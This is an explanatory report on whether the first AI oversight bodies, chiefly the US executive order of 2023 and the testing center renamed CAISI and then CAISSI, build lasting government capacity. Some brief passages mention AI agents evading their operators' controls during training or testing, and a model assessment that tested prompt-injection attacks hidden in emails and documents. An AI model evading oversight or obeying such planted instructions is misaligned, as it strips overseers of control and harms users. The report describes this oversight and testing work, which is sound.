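# Whether the offices created by the first AI laws become a base for stronger oversight

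## What state capacity means for AI oversight, and how offices gain or lose it

State capacity is a government's practical ability to carry out a task. In AI oversight, it depends on the staff, skill, money, information and legal power officials have to find out what developers are building and act on what they learn. Since 2023, the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and several American states have set up, or passed laws to set up, offices that test or monitor frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some of these offices are small, and some cannot compel developers to do anything.

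Suppose a government creates a weaker office, with forty engineers, a modest budget and testing agreements that companies can leave at any time. Is that government more likely to have binding rules on AI developers five years later, and to be able to enforce them, than if it had created nothing? Supporters expect the office to train the people and develop the methods that a later law will need, while sceptics expect politicians to take credit for having acted as the pressure for a law fades. Political scientists have studied the general question for decades, mostly through pensions, post offices and federal bureaus, and much of what they know applies to AI offices too.

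### Five measures of capacity

Dincecco and Wang's *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy* summarizes the sociologist Michael Mann's definition of state capacity as a state's ability to attain its intended policy goals. This is a fair starting point but too broad for grading a single office. The usual lists of capacities are no better suited to the job, because they are meant for comparing whole countries. The Niskanen Center's *Good Data on Good Government*, for example, breaks capacity into raising taxes, maintaining order and providing public goods, categories that are little help in assessing a team of forty engineers in a ministry. Hanson and Sigman (2021) warn that researchers without a clear definition may choose measures that are irrelevant to their question. Lindvall and Teorell's *State Capacity as Power* (2016) draws a more useful distinction between resources, policy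 instruments and power. A budget is a resource and a reporting duty is an instrument, and a government can have both without changing what any company does.

For an AI office, five things matter.

| Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | Whether an act of the legislature fixes the office's existence and duties (a statutory footing), or an executive decision that the next executive can revoke alone |
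| Money | The size of the budget, how regularly it arrives, and who can withhold it |
| Staff and skill | How many people can do the technical work, and how long they stay |
| Access to information | Which models, documents and incident reports officials see, how early, and whether by right or by the developer's consent |
| Power to act | What officials can do with a finding: publish it, order a change, impose a fine, block a release |

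An office can be strong on some of these measures and weak on others, so a single combined score would hide its weaknesses. For example, a testing institute that a minister set up by memorandum might have excellent engineers and receive models weeks before release because companies find its feedback useful. But a new minister could quickly close it, and if its engineers found something alarming, they could only write to the company. A unit in a state attorney general's office might have a statute behind it and the power to fine, but no staff who can tell a sound safety evaluation from a poor one.

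### How an office might gain authority

The best-known account of how weak agencies become strong is Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001). It covers American executive agencies between 1862 and 1928, and explains why the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture came to make new policy largely on their own initiative while the Interior Department did not. Carpenter calls an agency autonomous when its officials pursue their own course and elected politicians go along with it despite preferring another. He argues that mid-level officials earned this autonomy by building a reputation, among many different kinds of supporters, for doing something useful that nobody else could do, which made it politically risky to refuse them. His largest later example is the Food and Drug Administration, the subject of *Reputation and Power*.

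Applied to an AI office, the argument begins with staff who test models, learn which tests are informative, and come to know more than the legislators who fund them. If outsiders notice, the office gains a reputation. Carpenter emphasizes the variety of those outsiders, which matters because an office admired by only one party or one circle of researchers is vulnerable when that group loses influence. Some of the outsiders then come to depend on the office. Insurers might use its results to price policies, or procurement officers might require its tests, which gives them their own reason to defend it. When a serious incident creates demand for action, the office has a workable proposal ready and staff who could carry it out.

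Not everyone accepts Carpenter's history. His evidence includes the closing of the fourth-class post offices, small local offices that parties used as patronage, in which Republican patrons fared no better than anyone else. According to a reader's notes on Carpenter's *State Building through Reputation Building*, another political scientist, Kernell, objects that Congress wanted those offices closed and used the Post Office to hide its own support for the idea. Carpenter published a reply. If Kernell is right, an agency that seems to have won its independence may only be doing what legislators privately want, and an AI office could build an excellent reputation and still gain no power until a majority of legislators chose to give it some.

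The steps about dependent allies and about crises belong to a second body of work, on policy feedback, the idea that a policy changes the politics that follow it. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) reviewed this literature and sorted it into two mechanisms. Policies give people resources and incentives, and they give people information that shapes how they interpret the world. Civil War pensions are a standard example of the first mechanism. After Congress made the early pensions more generous, veterans organized to demand better ones. Feedback can also create opponents. The American regulatory statutes of the early 1970s applied across many industries at once, and executives who had seen little in common responded by forming or reviving broad business lobbies such as the Business Roundtable. An AI office with real duties should expect some supporters and some opponents to organize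 in response to its work.

Pierson's examples of crises are the closest historical match to the hope that small AI offices will become a base for stronger oversight. In each country, the existing administration narrowed the choice of response. When the Great Depression came, Sweden already had an administration that ran public works, and officials could use it to create jobs on a large scale. Britain's administration had grown up around unemployment insurance, so expanding benefits was easier there than running public works. In the American energy crisis of the 1970s, earlier policy had left expertise scarce and scattered, and policymakers had little on which to build new powers.

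Yet Pierson calls this effect on the capacity of government the "least well established" of all those he reviewed. Illustrations are easy to find and often persuasive, he writes, but nobody had shown how often the effect occurs or under what conditions. He guessed that past policy should matter most where a task needs specialized skills rather than a generally competent civil service, and where carrying it out requires intrusive and complex oversight. Testing frontier models fits that description well. But Pierson also discusses a study of unemployment insurance in five American states, where expert support achieved little without strong backing in the legislature, even though an existing network of experienced experts helped Wisconsin adopt the insurance early.

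People also learn from how earlier programs were run. Reformers saw Civil War pensions as a patronage scandal, and that memory held back federal social spending for decades. A badly run AI office could hold back AI regulation in the same way, because opponents would cite its failures against the next proposal.

### How an office loses it

Repeal is the obvious route, and the least subtle. The others can leave the office standing. Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, argue that slow, piecemeal change can matter as much as abrupt transformation. Their opening example is the British House of Lords, which took shape in the thirteenth century out of informal consultations between the Crown and landowners, was an entrenched hereditary chamber by the early nineteenth, and then outlived the aristocratic order that had produced it. They distinguish four patterns:

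- **Displacement:** new rules replace the old ones.
- **Layering:** legislators add new rules on top of or beside the old, which changes how the old ones work.
- **Drift:** the rules stay the same while the world moves, so that their effect shrinks.
- **Conversion:** the people in charge turn existing rules or structures to a different purpose.

Drift is a particular danger in AI because the technology changes faster than legislatures act. If a law covers models above a fixed amount of training computation, and developers learn to produce dangerous capabilities with less, the law weakens even though no one has voted to change it. Conversion is easier to spot. A government can keep an office's staff, budget and building but tell it to promote domestic industry instead of testing for severe risks. A new name is only sometimes a sign of conversion, so the three names the US testing center has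 had since 2023 are not enough to show whether its work has changed.

Congress can also weaken an office by withholding money. In the US Congress, authorization (permission to spend up to a sum) and appropriation (the act that provides the money) are separate decisions, so an office can exist in law and have almost nothing to spend. Appointments can weaken an office even less visibly. Lewis (2002) points out in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that an agency's policies depend partly on its place in the government and on how deeply political appointments reach into it. A head who disagrees with the office's mission can do a lot of damage by leaving posts empty and reports unpublished.

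Staff can also leave, often for the companies whose models they were testing. This is worse than an ordinary vacancy because, as Pierson summarizes the research on regulatory capture, an industry gains influence over a policy when it controls the information and skilled people the policy depends on. An AI office has that dependence from the first day if it can examine models only with the developers' consent and recruits from a labor market that a few developers dominate.

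The remaining danger is that ministers use the office to excuse the lack of a law. Pierson's discussion of lock-in comes nearest to a theory of this. He argues that once a policy has momentum, alternatives that were once viable stop looking plausible, and the issue drops out of politics without a visible fight over the abandoned option. The match is only partial, because his cases are suburban housing and public pensions, where millions of people had made commitments they could not easily reverse. A testing office creates few such commitments. Pierson adds that an analyst needs a comparison case without lock-in to detect the effect. Anyone who claims that an AI institute delayed a law would therefore need to show what happened in a similar country that never built one, which is hard because so few governments are active in the field.

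### How often agencies end

Until recently, many political scientists thought that government agencies were effectively permanent and that supporters of a new office need not worry about its survival. The study most often cited for this view is Kaufman (1976), *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, which compared the organizations inside US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Only 27 of the 1923 organizations, about 15 percent, had disappeared.

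The two snapshots both miss any agency that Congress created in, say, 1933 and closed in 1946, as well as any that closed before 1923. Kaufman admitted this bias. Lewis, who criticized it at length, adds that the sample covered only the cabinet departments, where agencies may be more durable than elsewhere.

For his own study, Lewis used the *United States Government Manual*, the federal government's directory, to list 426 agencies created after 1945, and followed each from its creation to the end of 1997. By then 251 had ended. He gives this as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent, which is the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article.

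To find out what raised the risk, Lewis used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool in medical survival research. The hazard is the chance that an agency ends at a given age, given that it has lasted until then. The model leaves the underlying hazard at each age, h₀(t), unspecified and estimates how far each circumstance x multiplies it:

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Lewis estimated that the hazard was about two thirds higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency began (a coefficient of 0.52). When one party held both Congress and the presidency, the hazard was about twice as high as under divided government, presumably because an agency's defenders then had no branch from which to protect it. A change of majority in the House had no clear effect by itself. Wartime multiplied the hazard by about two and a half.

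An agency is most at risk when one party created it while in full control of government and the other party later takes full control. Lewis estimates that this raises the hazard by 236 percent. He seems to have added the separate percentage effects, but effects in this kind of model should be multiplied, which gives a hazard almost five times the baseline. In his survival curves, such an agency was about 20 percent less likely to last ten years.

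Two of the control variables bear on the design of AI offices. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, a difference Kaufman had not found. Lewis's explanation is that ending a statutory agency takes legislation, and that such agencies have better chances to win allies on the committees that authorize and fund them. Some of the difference may instead arise because legislatures write statutes for missions that already have wide support. If so, a statute alone would reduce an unpopular office's risk of ending by less than half. Having a separate budget line made no reliable difference.

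Lewis's 59 percent is not a forecast for an AI institute. He excluded advisory bodies, research institutions and offices too small for the *Manual*, which probably rules out several of the offices whose survival people most want to predict. He also counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions all changed, even when its people carried on elsewhere, but not if it only changed its name or moved whole into a larger department. The National Biological Service therefore counts as a termination, although most of its staff and work went to the US Geological Survey. The Bureau of Mines, by contrast, lost its personnel and most of its functions, which is a very different outcome for someone who cares about expertise.

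Even so, *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004) assumes that closing an agency is irreversible, that replacing it with another is expensive, and that creating one is risky because it may defy its creators or do its job badly. If so, an opponent who can cut an agency's budget or change its director has good reason to try that first, and Lewis's data would not record either step as an agency death.

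### Why remembered successes mislead

Advocates of building institutions first like to cite agencies that began small and became powerful, but these examples are subject to selection bias. Lewis suggests that older American agencies seem durable partly because people remember the ones that still exist, and he names three that few people remember: the Grain Futures Administration, the US Railroad Administration and the US Shipping Board. If a hundred weak offices open and five grow strong, a historian who studies only those five can describe accurately how each gained its authority and still badly misjudge a weak office's odds of growing strong, because some of the other ninety-five may also have gathered knowledge, won admirers and drafted good proposals.

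The same bias can also make the pessimists' case look stronger. People report the closure of a well-known office and later cite it as a warning, but they overlook an office that does competent work for thirty years with modest powers.

Finding out how often weak offices gain authority would require listing every office of a given kind at its creation and following them all, as Lewis did to study survival. His data can't be used to measure changes in authority, because an agency still alive in 1997 might have gained power since its founding or lost nearly all of it. A single success such as the FDA can show that a weak office can become a strong regulator, and what people did at each stage, but not how many other offices started out weak and never became strong.

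## The 2023 US executive order: reporting rule, hiring drive and chief AI officers

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on October 30, 2023. Under the order, the largest AI developers had to report to the government, agencies recruited technical staff, and each agency had to name a chief AI officer. The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute alongside the order. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Following the reporting duty, the hiring drive and the chief AI officer posts from the start avoids some of the bias that comes from studying only the agencies people remember.

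Through an executive order, a president can direct how agencies use the powers and money Congress has already given them, but cannot give them new powers or money. Revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies did under it. Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed another (Federal Register, 2025) directing White House advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's.

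### The reporting duty

The reporting rule was the only one of the three measures that entitled officials to information about frontier models. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president compel companies to supply information relevant to national defense. Section 4.2 of his order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), covered any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could do well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or evading human control.

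It is hard to know before training whether a model will have such abilities, so the order used the amount of computation as a stand-in until the Commerce Department set its own conditions. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps), or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also applied to owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

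Companies had to disclose:

- current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior, and what the company did about the findings
- the existence, location and total computing power of large clusters

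The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, first carried out the duty through a mandatory one-off survey. It sent the survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September 2024 it proposed a standing system (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, companies would have emailed BIS about any qualifying training run or cluster planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies met the thresholds, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models.

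Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, defended the rule with much the same argument that supporters make for AI offices in general. He wrote that most ambitious proposals for regulating frontier AI require a government to collect and understand safety information, and that BIS would learn how by doing it. Companies already shared some information voluntarily, but they chose what to share and when. Under the rule, BIS would have chosen the questions, with civil and criminal penalties for companies that did not comply.

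Critics objected to the rule's legal basis. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that the Defense Production Act was an emergency statute that the government should not use in peacetime for purposes only loosely related to defense production. BIS had previously used section 705 of the act mostly for one-time assessments of an industry, including one of artificial intelligence in 1994, whereas the new reports would have continued indefinitely. Bullock thought the legal objection weak because the section is broadly worded and Congress has widened the act's definition of national defense over the years. He also expected that only a company subject to the rule could sue. None of the leading developers that commented opposed mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly, and OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized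 information relevant to national security.

No court settled the matter, because the Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*. The revocation of Biden's order then removed the instruction behind the proposal. BIS was left with the answers to one survey from January 2024. Section 705 forbids officials to publish such answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defense, and this protection does not depend on Biden's order. There seems to be no public account of what BIS learned from the survey or whether anyone there still uses it. Training plans from early 2024 would be of little help in overseeing current models anyway. The survey method and the staff who knew how to interpret the answers would have been more useful, but BIS had run the survey only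 once.

### The hiring drive

Biden's order also set up an AI and Tech Talent Task Force to speed up recruitment. Its first report, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), counted more than 172 hires by the end of March 2024. Agencies reported hiring over 150 of them directly, and the rest came through two fellowship and technology programs. Agencies outside the Defense Department planned to hire over 500 more by September 2025 and said they needed 350 beyond those. By July the total was 200, according to Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far*. In November the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central human resources agency, reported over 250 hires in the past year (OPM, 2024).

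These totals overstate the number of people who could examine a frontier model. The task force counted "AI-enabling" roles as well as AI roles, so its figures could include product managers, lawyers and technical recruiters. Many of the technical hires also did work unrelated to overseeing AI developers. The Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps, which the task force called one of the most successful uses of the new hiring powers, planned to hire fifty technologists for work such as airport screening, border security and cyber defense. The task force listed regulatory and policy capacity as one of three aims for the drive, but did not say how many people it had hired for each.

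OPM gave agencies direct-hire authority for several AI-related occupations, which let them skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates. Agencies used it in about 30 percent of their AI job postings. OPM also allowed temporary appointments of up to four years outside the normal competitive process. Pat Tamburrino, a former chief human capital officer at the Defense Department, told Government Executive (2024) that making the government better at hiring mattered more than the early numbers. Michael Boyce, who directed the AI Corps, complained in GovCIO Media's *Federal AI Chiefs Laud Hiring Authorities in Search for AI Talent* that agencies still advertised AI jobs under the title "IT specialist", which many AI technologists did not recognize.

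There appears to be no public count of the AI specialists who left the federal government in 2025, or of how many of the 250 remained at the end of the year. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Partners With AI Firms to Build Tech Talent Pipeline* (2025) reports that the government shed more than 300,000 jobs that year, but that figure covers every occupation. A good count would need a reliable starting figure for each agency. Nordot reported in 2024 that OPM's duties include estimating how many federal employees work in AI-related positions. But agencies mostly do their own recruiting, and the hiring totals relied on what they chose to report.

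The losses may well have been heavy. New federal employees usually serve a probationary period in which managers can dismiss them more easily, and many people hired in 2024 would still have been in theirs when the cuts began. Those on temporary appointments also had little protection. Trump's Executive Order 14158 also repurposed the US Digital Service, one of the programs that recruited for the drive, renaming it the US DOGE Service and putting it to work on his government efficiency campaign. This is close to what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion. But this evidence doesn't show how many AI specialists left, and the 300,000 figure can't be used as an estimate of that number.

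By December 2025 the administration was recruiting again. It announced the US Tech Force, an OPM-led program to hire 1,000 mostly early-career technologists across the government, about twice the number that civilian agencies had planned to hire by September 2025. 3L3C's *Federal Tech Force*, a blog post by a technology vendor, describes two-year tours with expected pay of $150,000 to $200,000. The pay should help the government compete with companies, but two years is a short time to learn a specialized job and train a successor. More than a dozen companies are partners, including xAI, which develops frontier models. If an oversight office drew its staff from the program, it might rely on a company it was supposed to oversee.

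### Chief AI officers

Biden's order told the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, to require a chief AI officer at each agency. These officers were to coordinate their agency's use of AI, encourage new uses and manage the risks. They had no authority over how developers trained or released models. Their most direct way to influence developers was through purchasing, where the order called for advice on testing AI products and independently checking vendors' claims about them.

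The budget office's March 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, created the posts and set minimum safeguards for government uses of AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to test such systems, monitor them after deployment and give people a way to challenge harmful decisions. They had to stop using systems that did not comply unless an officer granted a waiver. Large agencies also needed a board of senior leaders to govern AI, and an interagency council brought the officers together.

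In April 2025 the budget office replaced this memorandum with M-25-21, which kept the chief AI officers, the agency boards and the council. It also kept a set of minimum safeguards, including testing before deployment and human oversight, but merged the separate categories for rights and safety into one, called high-impact AI. It dropped the specific duties to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, and gave the officers a stronger mandate to speed up adoption and remove internal obstacles to it. An agency could therefore keep the same chief AI officer while changing much of the officer's work.

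### Why the results differed

Of the three measures, the reporting duty had the strongest statutory basis, but it was the one that ended. The Defense Production Act allows a president to demand information but does not require it, so the next president could end the reports by no longer requesting them. Lewis's finding that statutory agencies are about half as likely to end concerns agencies that Congress itself created, which have much firmer protection. Bullock hoped that Congress would eventually authorize the reports explicitly, but it did not. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* notes that Washington had struggled to advance any AI legislation beyond the order. The power to demand information can still outlast this use of it if Congress keeps renewing the act. A House committee approved a bill to modernize the act by 41 votes to 0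 in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

The time and money required of industry explain little of what happened to the reporting rule. BIS expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total. For fifteen companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time, and these were some of the best-funded companies in the world. But the new administration objected to burdens on developers as a matter of principle. In May 2025, when BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a measure from late in Biden's term on exports of advanced AI technology, it called the requirements burdensome and said they would have stifled innovation. The reporting rule was far less demanding, but it was among the policies Trump had campaigned against.

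Whether officials had finished the work seems to matter more. Much of what the order asked for in reports, recommendations and research was complete when Trump revoked it, and an industry lobbyist quoted in IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden’s AI safety executive order* expected those results to stay in place unless agencies replaced them. The chief AI officers were also at work by then. Hiring was about half done, and the reporting rule was still a proposal. But finishing the reporting rule might only have delayed its end. BIS had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, but the official in charge told enforcement staff to ignore it before BIS had published a formal repeal.

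The best explanation is how useful each part of the order was to the new administration, and some of the evidence for this predates the outcome. In December 2020, near the end of his first term, Trump signed an order on the government's own use of AI that told agencies to name responsible officials. Biden's order gave those officials' duties to the chief AI officers, so the posts served an aim that both presidents shared. In his June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which also set up a voluntary review of models before release, Trump took credit for both "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers and speeding up AI adoption in government. Usefulness is a weaker explanation for what happened to the staff. The administration wanted technologists enough to announce 1,000 posts in December 2025, but it had spent the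 year cutting the workforce without any visible attempt to protect the technologists it already had.

BIS has kept other powers over developers. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the government has since applied export controls to Anthropic's latest frontier model. BIS can therefore restrict where a model goes, but it never received the quarterly reports that would have shown what companies planned to train next.

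## The US AI testing center, from AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The US government's main office for testing frontier AI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Its staff test models from the leading American developers, often before release, and write guidance on testing and security. The developers take part voluntarily, and nobody in government or industry has to act on what the staff find.

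### Creation inside NIST

The Commerce Department put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement science and technical standards. An online wiki's profile, *US AI Safety Institute*, dates the announcement to the UK AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Elizabeth Kelly became director in February 2024, with Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. By December 2024, more than 280 organizations had joined the institute's consortium.

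According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the AI Safety Institute's first mission was to lead American work on AI safety and trust, including the evaluation of advanced models. Leading developers agreed to share details of their models. Early entries in NIST's news list include a joint pre-deployment test with the British institute and a second public draft of guidelines.

Companies already worked with NIST on voluntary standards, so it suited an office that depended on their cooperation. It was a less obvious place for staff who might have to report unwelcome findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with a testing office's concern for safety.

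### What the new names changed

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. In an announcement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, his department complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. It assigned CAISI to review foreign AI systems, coordinate with defense and intelligence agencies, and represent the United States in international discussions. All three tasks are in the current mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page.

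| Compared with the AI Safety Institute | Tasks in the current mission |
|---|---|
| Kept | Evaluating advanced models; voluntary agreements with developers; guidelines and best practices |
| Added | Serving as industry's main contact in government; comparing American and foreign systems; looking for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems; resisting "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation; securing American dominance of international standards |
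| Dropped | Safety and trust as stated aims |

The current statement limits evaluations to "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. That wording makes it harder for staff to justify studying dangers that no model has yet shown. CAISSI has still addressed one of the central worries of AI safety researchers. In October 2026, it and two federal security agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents evade their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

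Opinions of the 2025 change differed less than the announcement's tone might suggest. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the focus on security vulnerabilities and model evaluation, and said the center still needed to be given enough resources and authority. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a House hearing in early 2026 that the office had "many of the same functions" under both administrations. At the same hearing, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the center should focus on standards. The change was partly what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion, since an office created to work on safety now also has to argue against foreign regulation, but testing remained a large part of its job.

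The second renaming changed even less. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order telling agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order defined the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. By the next day NIST had retitled its page on AI, and by mid-October news reports were calling the center CAISSI. Apart from the abbreviation, CAISSI's mission opens with the same sentence as CAISI's, which survives on Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* partner page.

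### Money and staff

Congress gave the center $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the center also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the government. Spread over two years, the loan raised the center's 2026 funding to about $15 million. If the center has to repay it, part of the increase will come out of later budgets.

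The government does not appear to publish a headcount for the center. Transformer wrote in July 2026 that the British institute had more than three times as many staff. It also described the center's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington and identified Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models, as the center's head of AI safety. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISSI had "experienced departures" without saying how many.

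Hiring more people like him is expensive. Kratsios told another House hearing in July that testing specialists could easily earn more at a company and that the center needed money to bring them in for "tours of duty". A small team that recruits this way can lose much of its knowledge of a subject when one or two people leave.

### What the staff can do

CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 gives a good picture of the center's abilities. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, meaning that anyone can download and run it. Z.ai released it on June 16, 2026, and 22 days later CAISI completed its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

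The staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own cloud servers, so they did not have to send their test questions to Z.ai. They checked the setup by reproducing two of the company's published scores. Then they compared the model with American models and with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, on tests of cyber skills, software engineering, science and mathematics.

Problems from public tests can end up in a model's training data, so CAISI had written a private test, PortBench. In it, a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language and has to pass hidden checks. The table shows scores on PortBench and two public tests. In ExploitBench, models try to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

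| Test (percent) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (cyber, public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 was six points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 36 points behind on the private one, PortBench. Some of the difference may come from PortBench being harder, but the gap was large enough for CAISI to dispute Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 ranked roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

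The staff combined results from many tests using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty at the same time. On CAISI's scale, every additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91 percent. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

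The safety results were mixed. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests. But when the staff gave it ten tasks that involved building exploits, without stating any bad intent, it never refused. A tester who had tried only the first kind of request would have thought its safeguards were much better than they were. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it through instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents.

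Some of these samples are small, and most of the capability scores measure only whether the model got the right result. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that a tester who looks only at an agent's final answer can miss a serious mistake along the way, and that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act. The assessment also does not test whether the model would evade its operators' control.

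CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission because the weights were public. It depends on developers for access to the best American models. Its capability scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 came from versions that were unavailable to ordinary users and had some safeguards switched off. If a developer stopped cooperating, CAISI could test only the public version of a model, and only after its release.

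### The events of 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director. The White House forced him out after four days. Some unnamed officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article published in the Hindustan Times. If they were right, recruiting is harder for the center, because many of the people best qualified to run it have worked for one of the companies it tests. Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced Burns the same month.

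In May the center announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement, still available as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The Commerce Department then removed it from its website without explanation. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI security.

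Trump signed that order on June 2, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The following week the Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the order. This report also relied on unnamed people, who said that testing continued internally. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

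The halt was not complete, as NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on July 17, more than a month after the Journal's report. Officials may have objected mainly to publishing findings about American models, or may have made an exception for a foreign competitor, but nobody in the government seems to have explained the decision. Several accounts say the center "stopped publishing", which is too broad because it has also issued guidance, but its public assessments of models do seem to have stopped after July. In late November, the news section of its page still featured the July assessment.

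Fall resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of the center, and that Commerce officials expected to name a permanent successor within weeks. An unnamed department official said Fall's appointment had been temporary from the start. The center still had no permanent director in November.

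Members of Congress began asking in August why the public assessments had stopped, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). The article does not identify the members or report whether they got an answer.

On October 12 The Information, a technology news site, reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. It cited an unnamed White House official, according to a Reuters summary published by CNA (2026). A senior Commerce official, also unnamed, told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center. If so, Cairncross was already helping to manage CAISI when he told it to stop publishing.

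The Associated Press reported on November 8 that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI. The November account may describe a later stage of the October plan, or a looser arrangement that replaced it. Neither account comes with a public document. But a serving White House official and two former officials are unlikely to share a motive for inventing the same change, so the general direction of the change is fairly credible.

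### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists four leaders: Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the Office of Personnel Management. The Force deals with companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

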